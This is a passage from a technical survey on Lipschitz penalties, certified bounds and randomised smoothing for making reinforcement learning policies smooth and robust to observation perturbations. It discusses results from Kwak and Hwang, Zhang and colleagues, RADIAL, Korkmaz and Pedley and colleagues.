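CAPS and L2C2 both use synthetic observations in their comparisons, and some of these may be physically impossible. In ASAP, Kwak and Hwang instead treat two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. An extra output of the network is trained to predict the next action from the previous observation. If several next states are possible, the prediction approaches the average action over them. The penalty is the squared distance between the actual action and this prediction.

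ASAP also adopts a temporal penalty from Grad-CAPS, a 2024 method. The penalty depends on the second difference,

a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}.

The sequence 0, 0.5, 1 has a second difference of zero, while 0, 1, 0 has one of −2. A steady change in a motor's torque therefore incurs no penalty, but shaking back and forth does.

Kwak and Hwang trained all these methods on six simulated tasks. Their oscillation score averages the frequencies in the action signal, weighted by amplitude, so a lower score means smoother control. The table shows results for three robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

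| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper oscillation | Walker reward | Walker oscillation | Ant reward | Ant oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 | 1,434 | 1.497 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 | 2,185 | 1.259 |
| Original L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 | 1,393 | 1.459 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 | 2,419 | 1.121 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 | 2,574 | 1.092 |

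ASAP reduced the score by 43% on average over the six tasks with PPO and by 28% with soft actor-critic. It usually kept more of the reward than CAPS or L2C2, but rewards varied widely, with standard deviations of around 1,000 for Hopper and Walker.

Most of the smoothing came from the second-difference penalty. That penalty alone lowered Hopper's score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding ASAP's spatial penalty lowered it to 0.179. On Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.541 with the first penalty and to 0.345 with both.

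The theory behind the spatial penalty doesn't explain even that smaller gain. Kwak and Hwang prove that similar states lie within a distance proportional to the random noise in the environment. The simulated physics of Hopper and Walker has no such noise, so this distance is zero. The spatial penalty may still work because the agent tries different actions from the same state during training, which lead to different next states.

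On a simulated Franka robot arm with noisy observations, ASAP reduced the average distance from the target from 0.90 cm to 0.62 cm. In a cube-lifting task, it cut oscillation by 60% with almost the same average reward, but the standard deviation of the reward doubled. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty may have restricted exploration too much in some training runs.

ASAP and the redesigned L2C2 have largely superseded the original CAPS and L2C2 results. We can't tell which of the two newer methods is better, because Kobayashi and Yamanaka left ASAP out of their tests (it needs an extra network output) and Kwak and Hwang tested only the original L2C2. Neither pair tested their policies against adversarial attacks, so their results show smoother motion but provide little evidence about worst-case errors.

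### Penalties on the gradient

In 2024, researchers working on humanoid walking introduced Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP. To reduce jitter, LCP penalises

‖∇ₓ log π(a|x)‖²,

the squared gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation. This gradient depends on the spread σ of the actions as well as on the slope of the policy. Training can therefore lower the penalty by flattening the policy or, if it also learns σ, by making the actions more random.

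A gradient also describes a policy only in an extremely small neighbourhood of each point. A policy shaped like a staircase has zero slope on every step, so a sampled gradient penalty may miss the jumps between steps. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested LCP with noisy observations and found that it caused jitter on the double pendulum with one of their algorithms, which they attribute to this small neighbourhood. They chose the penalty weight to keep training stable on that task, so a different weight might have worked better on other tasks.

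*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* extends the idea from smoothness to compliance, which means how far the robot gives way when something pushes it. On many humanoids, the policy outputs target joint positions and a simple motor controller pulls each joint towards its target. If the policy's Jacobian with respect to the joint positions is J, the robot's effective stiffness is approximately

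K_eq = K_p (I − αJ),

where K_p is the stiffness of the motor controller and α scales the policy's output. Take one joint with K_p = 100 and α = 0.25.

| Policy slope J | Effective stiffness |
|---|---|
| −2 | 150 |
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3.2 | 20 |

A policy that ignores the joint position leaves the joint as stiff as the motor controller makes it. A softer joint needs a target that moves with it, which requires a steeper policy. Forcing the Lipschitz constant towards zero therefore can't produce a very soft robot. The extension penalises excess stiffness directly and lets the designer set a different limit for each direction, so a robot can have a soft hand while its body holds its height firmly.

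The printed formula for the penalty doesn't quite match this aim. With one joint, it limits the stiffness to the square root of the chosen budget, so a budget of 100 would allow a stiffness of only 10. In simulation, the stiffness measured with a 40-newton force on the hand was about 1,000 N/m when the limit was 1,000, but about 400 when the limit was 200. The limit clearly affected the robot's behavior, but it was not a reliable upper bound.

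In simulated walking, an ordinary gradient penalty cut action jitter from 41,300 to 35,200 and energy use by a third. The directional version with the compliant setting lowered action jitter to 31,900 with about the same energy use. Both penalties made joint velocities slightly more jittery. With the directional version, the hand of a real Unitree G1 humanoid settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4 after a falling 2.5 kg weight jerked it. The comparison policy had no penalty on action jitter and only a tenth of the usual penalties on joint motion and torque, which probably enlarged these gains.

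### Penalties on the worst change in output

Zhang and colleagues protect against an attacker by penalising the largest change in the policy's output that any allowed false reading can cause. Their upper bound on the value lost to such an attack motivates the penalty, whose form depends on what the policy outputs.

For a deterministic controller, the penalty at each sampled observation x is proportional to

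max ‖π(x̂) − π(x)‖, over all x̂ within ε of x.

For a policy with normally distributed actions, the penalty is the squared change in the mean divided by the variance. For a greedy policy, it is the largest lead that any other action can gain over the preferred action. This second penalty stops affecting training once the preferred action stays ahead by a small fixed margin for every allowed reading.

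Each training step therefore includes a search for the worst reading. Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from x itself, because the squared change is zero there and so is its gradient. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search, which gives a lower bound on the worst change, or compute an upper bound by tracking ranges of values through the network.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute such a bound. If an input x lies within r of a centre c, wx + b lies within |w|r of wc + b. With several inputs, the |w|r terms add up. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so we can apply it to both ends of each range and pass the new range to the next layer.

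The calculation is fast, but it treats the units' ranges as independent. For example, the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has two units. When x is between 0.9 and 1.1, their ranges are 1.9 to 2.1 and 0.9 to 1.1, so the calculation gives an output between 0.8 and 1.2. The true output is always 1, because both units rise at the same rate.

Linear relaxation tracks such connections. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and expresses the output's bounds as linear functions of the original input. In the example, both units are active throughout the range, so each unit's two lines coincide, at x + 1 for one unit and x for the other, and the difference between the units is exactly 1. When a unit's input range crosses zero, its two lines differ and the bounds remain somewhat loose.

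### Rewards under attack

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions of their penalty with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots. They rescaled the observations, limited the ℓ∞ norm of each change to them, and took the lowest reward over five types of attack.

| Task and error size | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Random search, no attack | Random search, worst attack | Relaxation, no attack | Relaxation, worst attack |
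|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The penalty improved the worst case in every task and barely reduced the reward when there was no attack. When training was repeated at least 15 times per task, most of the penalised policies again did better under attack. Training on attacked observations without the penalty failed. On Hopper, a policy attacked in half of its training steps earned a reward of only 174, even with correct observations.

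The results depended heavily on the attack. An attack that used the value estimates from training barely affected the ordinary Walker2d policy, which still scored 4,589. The strongest attack reduced the policy's score to 914.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADIAL, which also uses interval bounds but targets harmful changes more closely. For a greedy policy, it finds the range of scores each action could have under an attack. It then penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and each worse action's range, multiplied by the difference between their current scores. If two actions have equal scores, the overlap adds no penalty. For PPO, RADIAL evaluates the training loss as if the attack had made good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the bounds allow.

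They compared RADIAL with SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues' method for greedy policies, on four Atari games. The attack changed each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They also computed a pessimistic score by assuming that, at each step, the agent takes the action the network rates lowest among those the bounds can't rule out.

| Game | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, attack | SA-DQN, pessimistic score | RADIAL, no attack | RADIAL, attack | RADIAL, pessimistic score |
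|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

On RoadRunner, SA-DQN seemed robust to the attack but had a pessimistic score of zero. Either a better attack could ruin its score, or the bounds were too loose to rule out actions that no attack can cause. There is much less doubt about RADIAL's robustness in that game. RADIAL also trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

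RADIAL's results on robots are less certain because Oikarinen and colleagues tested its policies there only with an attack that maximises the change in action. They report that its Hopper policy earned 3,252 under attacks of size 0.075, compared with 3,165 for Zhang and colleagues' penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' Hopper tests, one of their penalised policies earned 3,443 under this type of attack but 1,236 under a stronger one.

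Robust training can also lower scores when there is no attack. In Jumper, RADIAL scored 6.59 on the training levels, compared with 8.69 for ordinary PPO. In Fruitbot, another game with randomly generated levels, both scored about 26 on new levels without an attack. An attack of size 5/255 reduced PPO's score to 8.5 but left RADIAL's at 25.8.

SortRL, which has a built-in Lipschitz bound, later beat both methods' results from 2020 and 2021 in most of the Atari tests at 5/255.

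### When a verifier turns a penalty into a certificate

A policy trained with a penalty can perform well under attack without being provably robust, as Zhang and colleagues found on Pong. They trained one policy by searching for bad perturbations and another with relaxation bounds. Both scored a perfect 21 under attack. Using the relaxation method, they certified every action of the second policy against perturbations of up to 1/255, but none of the first policy's actions. The first policy may have been just as robust, but the available bounds were too loose to prove it.

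If a game has no randomness, certifying every action also certifies the score, because an attack that can't change any action can't change what happens next. A single uncertified action removes that guarantee, since a different move could lead to frames nobody has checked. On RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues could certify only 47.5% of their policy's actions.

Even a 100% rate applies only to the frames in the tested episodes. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for their kind of training because such training gives no certificates on unseen data.

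A robot could run the verifier while it acts. If every reading within ε of the received one leads to the same action, the true reading would have led to that action too, because it also lies within ε. When this check fails, the robot could slow down or switch to a simpler controller. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses the bounds directly to choose the action with the highest guaranteed score.

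### Penalties on the critic

An actor learns from its critic's estimates, so a smoother critic can lead to a smoother policy. With one input and one action, the best action satisfies ∂Q/∂a = 0. Differentiating this condition with respect to x gives the policy's slope:

da/dx = (∂²Q/∂x∂a) / (−∂²Q/∂a²).

A small, rapid ripple in the critic can make the numerator large. For example, the error of 0.01 · a · sin(100x) discussed earlier raised the slope of the best action from 1 to 11. Penalizing differences in the critic's output between nearby observations discourages such ripples.

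A small Lipschitz constant for the critic doesn't guarantee a smooth policy, because rescaling all the Q-values changes the constant but not the best action.

L2C2 can penalise the value function as well as the policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suspect that the value penalty explains the good results first reported for L2C2, because the policy penalty had almost no effect in their tests. When a greedy policy selects among discrete actions by their Q-network scores, the penalty acts directly on those scores. Russo and Proutiere proposed Lipschitz regularisation for this case in 2019.

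A smoother critic can also help an attacker. In the strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker trains a new critic to estimate how much reward each action will bring. A penalty keeps the critic's estimates similar for similar actions, which gives the attacker a more reliable direction to push the policy.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The weight λ often has to be tuned separately for each task. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues tried six weights between 0.003 and 1. For DDPG, an algorithm with deterministic actions, they tried values from 0.1 to 3 on two small tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the others.

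Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose setting a target for the reward under attack instead. Training then maximises ordinary reward subject to

reward under the worst attack ≥ d.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. The weight rises when the worst-case reward is below d and falls when it is above d. Suppose d = 3,000 and λ changes by 0.0001 for each point of difference. A worst-case reward of 2,000 then raises λ by 0.1, and one of 3,500 lowers it by 0.05.

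The designer still has to choose d, but d is in units of reward, so it is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of 0.3. One option is to set d to the current policy's worst-case reward, so that each new policy must do at least as well under attack as the previous one.

They also explain why combining penalties has worked well in practice. They prove a two-part upper limit on the reward lost to an attack. RADIAL's loss reduces the first part, which is the average harm done by changed actions in the states the policy normally visits. Zhang and colleagues' penalty reduces the second part, which is proportional to the average total variation distance between the attacked and unattacked policies. This part is needed because changed actions take the agent to different states. Andam and colleagues find a similar decomposition for WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with a high value under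 the worst attack.

They also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound to the value derived earlier. The true worst-case reward is unknown during training, so Andam and colleagues replace it with estimates based on their upper limits, which can greatly overstate the loss. A learned weight can balance reward and robustness during training, but it doesn't certify the finished policy's reward.

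### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing gives a proven Lipschitz constant without any restriction on the network. Let f be a score between 0 and 1, and replace it with

g(x) = average of f(x + σZ),

where Z is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution for each input. The slope of g in a direction u of length 1 is

(1/σ) · average of f(x + σZ) · (u·Z).

This is largest if f is 1 wherever u·Z is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The average of the positive part of a standard normal variable is 1/√(2π), so g has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most

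1 / (σ√(2π)).

The limit is about 4 for σ = 0.1 and about 0.8 for σ = 0.5. It holds for any f, even a discontinuous one.

An action between −1 and 1 has twice the range, so the limit is also twice as large. With σ = 0.1, averaging lowers the constant of the steep policy tanh(200x) from 200 to about 8. It also weakens the policy's output near zero. At a reading of 0.02, the original policy outputs almost 1, while the averaged version outputs about 0.16.

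CROP, a method from 2021, applies this idea to Q-values, which it first limits to a known range. If we rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and the two best averaged scores are s₁ and s₂, the greedy action can't change as long as the error's ℓ2 size is below

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.052. The margin rule with a constant of 4 gives almost the same answer, 0.05. To certify the reward of a whole episode, CROP can also search through the action sequences that an attack could cause.

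The noise has to be strong to protect an image policy against changes to every pixel. Four frames of 84 × 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, and changing each by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.66. Even with σ = 0.5, half the brightness range, the certificate would need averaged scores of about 0.91 for the best action and 0.09 for the runner-up. An ordinary network is unlikely to play well with that much noise unless it was trained with it.

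The average also has to be estimated from a finite number of samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. With 10,000 samples, the true average could be up to 0.019 below the estimate at 99.9% confidence. A controller that makes 50 decisions per second would have to run its network 500,000 times per second to certify every decision.

### Attackers that adapt during an episode

Adding fresh noise of spread σ to each observation once, before the policy acts, and certifying the total reward would take less computation. However, the same proof does not directly apply to all the observations in an episode treated as one long vector, because it assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation before seeing the noise. In an episode, the noise at one step affects the action and the next state. An attacker who watches these can adjust the next perturbation, so the whole perturbation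 is no longer a fixed vector added to independent noise.

In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved a certificate that covers this case, in work on what they call policy smoothing. Their attacker has a total ℓ2 budget B for the episode and may decide how to spend it as the episode unfolds. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p without an attack, it succeeds under any such attack with probability at least

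Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the same guarantee as for an attacker who fixes the entire perturbation in advance. Individual actions may change, because the certificate concerns only the final result. They tested the approach on CartPole, Mountain Car, Pong and Freeway.

For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time with noise of spread 0.2, the guarantee is as follows.

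| Total budget B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 24% |

The budget covers the whole episode, so it isn't comparable with the per-step limits in the other experiments. An attacker who changes each of 1,000 observations by an ℓ2 size of 0.01 uses a total budget of 0.32, the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. At that budget, the guaranteed success rate is 38%.

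## When does a smaller constant fail to help, or do harm?

A policy that reacts too weakly to its observations can be as fragile as one that reacts too strongly. Suppose a system has a single state s that should stay at 0 but grows by 20% per step if nothing corrects it. The policy observes s with an error e of at most ε and applies a correction u:

s′ = 1.2s + u, with u = −k(s + e).

The policy's Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting u into the first equation gives

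s′ = (1.2 − k)s − ke.

Without errors, the state returns to 0 only if |1.2 − k| is below 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2, the corrections are too small to offset the growth. Above 2.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Between these limits, errors can keep the state away from 0 by up to

kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

The table gives the lasting distance from 0 for two kinds of error. The larger figure in each row is the greatest lasting distance that any sequence of errors can cause.

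| k | Error stays at +ε | Error alternates between +ε and −ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3ε | 0.16ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 2 | 1.1ε | 10ε |

Lowering k from 2 to 1.2 reduces the worst case from 10ε to 1.2ε, but lowering it to 0.3 raises the worst case to 3ε. With k = 0.3 and a constant error of ε, the state drifts to −3ε. There the policy receives a reading of −2ε and pushes back by 0.6ε, which only just cancels the 20% growth.

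The best constant also depends on the errors. If they are random and independent from step to step, the typical distance from 0 is smallest at k ≈ 0.37, far below the best value for the worst case. The closed-loop recursion does not reflect any of this, because its bound on how fast differences grow, a factor of 1.2 + k per step, is smallest at k = 0, where the policy does nothing and the state diverges.

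### A bound can be too tight

Barbara and colleagues found a similar optimum for their Sandwich policies. A Lipschitz bound of 3 was too tight for the pendulum, and a bound of 5 did worse than a bound of 10 in Pong. They suggest that a bound of 3 excludes every good pendulum policy, because the best one switches abruptly. The Pong network with a bound of 5 may have just needed more training.

Like the system above, an upright pendulum needs a minimum amount of feedback. Gravity's torque grows as the pendulum tilts, at a rate of about mgl per radian, where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass. The motor's opposing torque has to grow faster than that, so a policy with a smaller slope can't hold the pendulum up, however accurate the readings. The experiments don't separate this effect from the loss of sharp switches.

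Smoothing a policy can be dangerous when two opposite actions are both good but the actions between them are not. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a post, and x is the position of the post relative to the vehicle's path, in metres. Steering fully left (−1) or fully right (+1) avoids the post, but anything between −0.5 and +0.5 hits it. A continuous policy that steers one way for posts on the left and the other way for posts on the right must hit the post for some range of x. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, that range is at least 1/L metres wide, which is 5 millimetres for L = 200 and half a metre for L = 2. A small sensor error can reverse the steeper policy's decision, but both directions are safe as long as the vehicle doesn't keep switching between them.

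A bound on the scores may also limit how firmly a softmax policy can commit to a move. This is an inference from the definitions, which Barbara and colleagues did not test. Suppose "up" is right at one observation and "down" is right at another, a distance d away. If each score can change by at most Ld between them, the gap between the two scores can change by at most 2Ld. To give the right move a probability of p at both observations, the policy needs a gap of at least ln(p/(1 − p)) in favour of "up" at the first and the same gap in favour of "down" at the second. Therefore

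p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−Ld)).

With L = 10 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.73, so the policy picks a wrong move at least 27% of the time at one of the two observations. Raising p to 0.99 requires an L of at least 46. A greedy policy avoids the problem because even a tiny gap is enough for it to pick the right move every time. Multiplying the scores by a larger λ before the softmax also helps, but makes the probabilities more sensitive to errors. Barbara and colleagues trained their policies with PPO, which samples actions during training, so this limit could have slowed learning under the tightest bounds.

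### Changes that a norm describes badly

A Lipschitz bound limits the effect of changes that are small in a chosen norm. Some changes are large in every common norm but leave the right action the same. For example, if a lamp brightens every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 10 grey levels, the ℓ2 size of the change is 10 × 84 = 840. Shifting the view by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, which is the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm.

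Other changes are smaller but do alter the right action. If the ball in Pong covers two pixels and is 150 grey levels brighter than the background, moving it elsewhere changes the image by an ℓ2 size of only 300. A policy that kept the same action after every change of size up to 840 would have to ignore the ball. Lowering the Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because it sets the same bound on the effect of all changes of the same size.

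A policy can also have a large Lipschitz constant and be unaffected by a uniform change in brightness. The score 50(x₁ − x₂), which depends on the contrast between two pixels, has an ℓ2 constant of about 71 but doesn't change when both pixels brighten equally. The score x₁ + x₂ has a constant of only 1.4, yet it rises by 20 when both pixels brighten by 10. For this kind of change, the score's slope in the direction of the change matters more than the constant, which is its greatest slope in any direction.

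### Robustly trained agents and altered images

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on images with altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, rotation, shifts or a changed perspective. Making these changes requires no knowledge of the agent's network. Korkmaz again measured impact from 0 to 1, where 1 here means the game's minimum score.

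Ordinary double-DQN agents did about as badly on the altered images as under a Carlini–Wagner attack calculated from their own networks. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for the attack. That rotation moves the middle of each edge of an 84 × 84 image by about one pixel. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the attack.

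Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by RADIAL and SA-DDQN, two methods designed to resist attacks. SA-DDQN is a version of Zhang and colleagues' method for greedy policies.

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
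| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures don't show that robust training did harm. Nearly every agent failed almost completely, and the largest difference favours SA-DDQN, which played BankHeist normally on blurred images. But the other agents had little room to do worse than the ordinary ones, because Korkmaz used settings that had already ruined the ordinary agents' performance in the first experiment.

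The evidence of harm comes from a further test that varied the strength of four of the changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Over a wide range of settings, the robustly trained agents lost more of their score than the ordinary ones. When Korkmaz brightened the images by 3.1 to 20 grey levels, the robustly trained agent's impact was close to 1, while the ordinary agent's score hardly changed. These failures don't contradict SA-DDQN's certificates, which cover changes of at most one grey level per pixel. But they show that robustness to small changes in every direction can come with greater fragility to a slightly larger change in one direction.

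An earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), suggests why. It looked for the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and split each one into patterns of different spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail, and low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, such as altered brightness. The perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents.

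This fits the brightness result, but it doesn't show that robust training made the agents more sensitive to low frequencies. Suppose an ordinary agent changes its action after a high-frequency perturbation of at least size 1 or a low-frequency one of at least size 4. If robust training raises the first threshold to 8 and leaves the second at 4, the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action is now low-frequency, even though the agent is no more sensitive to low frequencies than before. The comparison at different brightness levels is therefore the stronger evidence.

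Korkmaz kept all these perturbations below 1/255, the size that SA-DDQN is meant to certify against, and concluded that they overcame the certified defence. A valid certificate guarantees that no perturbation within that size changes the action in the frame it covers, so the actions that changed must have been in frames without a valid certificate.

In another of Korkmaz's experiments, robust training removed some sensitivities, kept others and added new ones. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of pixels in an area it could never visit, while the robustly trained SA-DDQN agent was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to the area around the fuel gauge.

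In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) measured how sensitivity varies from frame to frame. Korkmaz looked for the directions in which a small step most favours a new action over the current one, and called them "non-Lipschitz directions", although the networks still have finite Lipschitz constants. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the gradients of SA-DDQN agents had much sharper peaks over time than those of ordinary agents. However, Korkmaz standardised the gradients, so the comparison shows how unevenly each agent's sensitivity was spread over time but not which agent was more sensitive. For example, an agent whose slope is usually 1 and occasionally 5 has sharper peaks than one whose slope is always 10, even though its slope is always lower.

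The sensitive directions also changed when the images did. Korkmaz found the main sensitive direction in one set of frames and measured the agent's sensitivity along it in normal play, as a share of the sensitivity along the main direction for normal play. In BankHeist, the share was 0.84 when both sets of frames came from normal play, but fell to 0.31 when the first set had altered brightness and contrast and to 0.10 when it was blurred. A penalty on the slope at ordinary frames may therefore do little to reduce sensitivity along the directions that matter once the lighting or focus changes.

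None of these three studies tests a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, so we don't know whether such networks would also do worse on altered images. The bound doesn't guarantee that they would do better, since a brightness change of size 840 could still move the scores by up to 840 times the bound.

### Does smoothness explain the gains from spectral normalisation?

Agents often play better with spectral normalisation, but Gogianu and colleagues found that most of the gain probably doesn't come from the smaller Lipschitz constant. They measured game scores without attacks, so their results concern how well agents learn rather than how robust they are.

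They normalised a single layer, usually the one before the output, and left the training settings unchanged. The table shows average scores on 54 Atari games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. C51 is a version of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future reward, and Rainbow combines this with several other improvements to DQN. Adam and RMSProp are optimisers, which turn gradients into weight updates.

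| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | 358 | 119 |
| The same, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| The same, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow, as published | 855 | 227 |
| DQN with RMSProp | 357 | 103 |
| The same, one layer normalised | 375 | 105 |

Normalising one layer doubled the mean score of DQN with Adam and lifted C51 above Rainbow. The same constraint made little difference with RMSProp. This dependence on the optimiser suggests that a smoother function is not enough by itself to improve play.

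In simplified Atari games, Gogianu and colleagues measured the largest gradient of the Q-value during play for ordinary and normalised agents, and compared it with the agents' scores. The rank correlation was −0.13 in Asterix, −0.15 in Seaquest, −0.20 in Breakout and −0.45 in Space Invaders. Smoother agents tended to score higher, but the tendency was weak in three of the four games. Normalisation made networks with three layers smoother, but some deeper networks became steeper and still played better.

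This measure may understate the benefit of smoothness, because better agents tend to have larger Q-values and therefore larger gradients, even if their choices are equally stable. Dividing each gradient by the typical gap between Q-values would give a fairer comparison.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the optimiser and leaving the network unconstrained. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, v, and of its square, s. In outline, it changes the weight by

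learning rate × v / (√s + η),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by very small numbers. Let ρ be the product of the spectral norms of the chosen layers. Dividing every gradient by ρ divides both v and √s by ρ, which has the same effect as replacing η with ρη. With v = √s = 0.001 and η = 0.0003, the fraction is 0.77 when ρ = 1 but only 0.25 when ρ = 10. As the weights grow, the updates shrink, most of all for weights with small gradients.

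Gogianu and colleagues tried dividing the gradients by ρ and, separately, multiplying η by ρ. Each method matched the gain from spectral normalisation and sometimes exceeded it. Both also worked when ρ included every hidden layer, whereas normalising all those layers made training fail. By contrast, penalising the gradient of the Q-values, which targets smoothness directly, usually lowered the scores and at best made no difference, even after careful tuning.

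These results are strong evidence that spectral normalisation helps DQN mainly by changing the weight updates. They don't quite rule out a role for smoothness, because smaller updates may also slow the growth of the weights and leave the network less steep. Measuring the slopes of the networks trained with the modified optimisers would help settle this. Either way, a higher score after spectral normalisation is not evidence that the agent has become more robust.

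### Pruning can lower the bound and raise the constant

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that pruning cannot raise a certain upper bound on the reward lost to observation perturbations. The theorem is weaker than the title, because a policy can become more fragile while its bound falls.

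Their bound starts from Zhang and colleagues' limit on lost value and replaces the change in action probabilities with a constant times Lε. For L, they use the ordinary product over the layers, but replace each spectral norm with a larger quantity that can't rise when a weight becomes zero, such as the Frobenius norm. Setting a weight to zero can raise the spectral norm. For example, changing the −1 to zero in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises its spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62.

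The same can happen to a whole policy. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input x, and the output is 10 times the first minus 9 times the second. The policy's slope is 10 − 9 = 1. Pruning the weight of −9 removes the offset and raises the slope to 10.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Pedley and colleagues' bound on L | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10 |

Pruning every weight lowers the bound to zero, but the policy's output no longer depends on its observations. In the system at the start of this section, the state diverges under such a policy.

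Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second theorem. They compare the pruned policy under attack with a reference policy that faces no attack, such as the best one, and show that the difference in reward is at most the sum of three terms:

- the reward that the unpruned policy already gives up without an attack
- a limit on the loss from pruning, proportional to the size of the removed weights and to how strongly the outputs depend on them
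- a limit on the loss from the attack, proportional to the pruned network's bound on L and to ε.

Pruning does not change the first term, tends to raise the second and lowers the third, so a moderate amount may be best. The theorem describes this trade-off, but its bounds are far too loose to identify the best amount. With γ at 0.99, the policies' action spread of 0.1 and the Hopper robot's error size of 0.075, the third term is below the largest possible loss only if the bound on L is below about 0.03, and a policy that flat would hardly respond to the robot's state.

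They also use a constant of 1/4 to convert changes in softmax scores, measured in ℓ2, into total variation distance. The constant should be √2/4. If two equal scores move by +0.1 and −0.1, 1/4 gives a maximum distance of 0.035, but the actual distance is 0.050. The experiments use normally distributed actions, so the error doesn't affect them.

Pedley and colleagues pruned networks while training them with PPO plus the penalty from Zhang and colleagues. They tested four types of attack on three simulated robots, with five training runs per setting. For each robot, they picked the "sweet spot", the level of pruning where the average of the rewards with and without attacks was highest. The table shows the results of removing the smallest weights, with rewards scaled so that the unpruned network's reward is 1.

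| Robot | Weights removed | Reward without attack | Reward under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |

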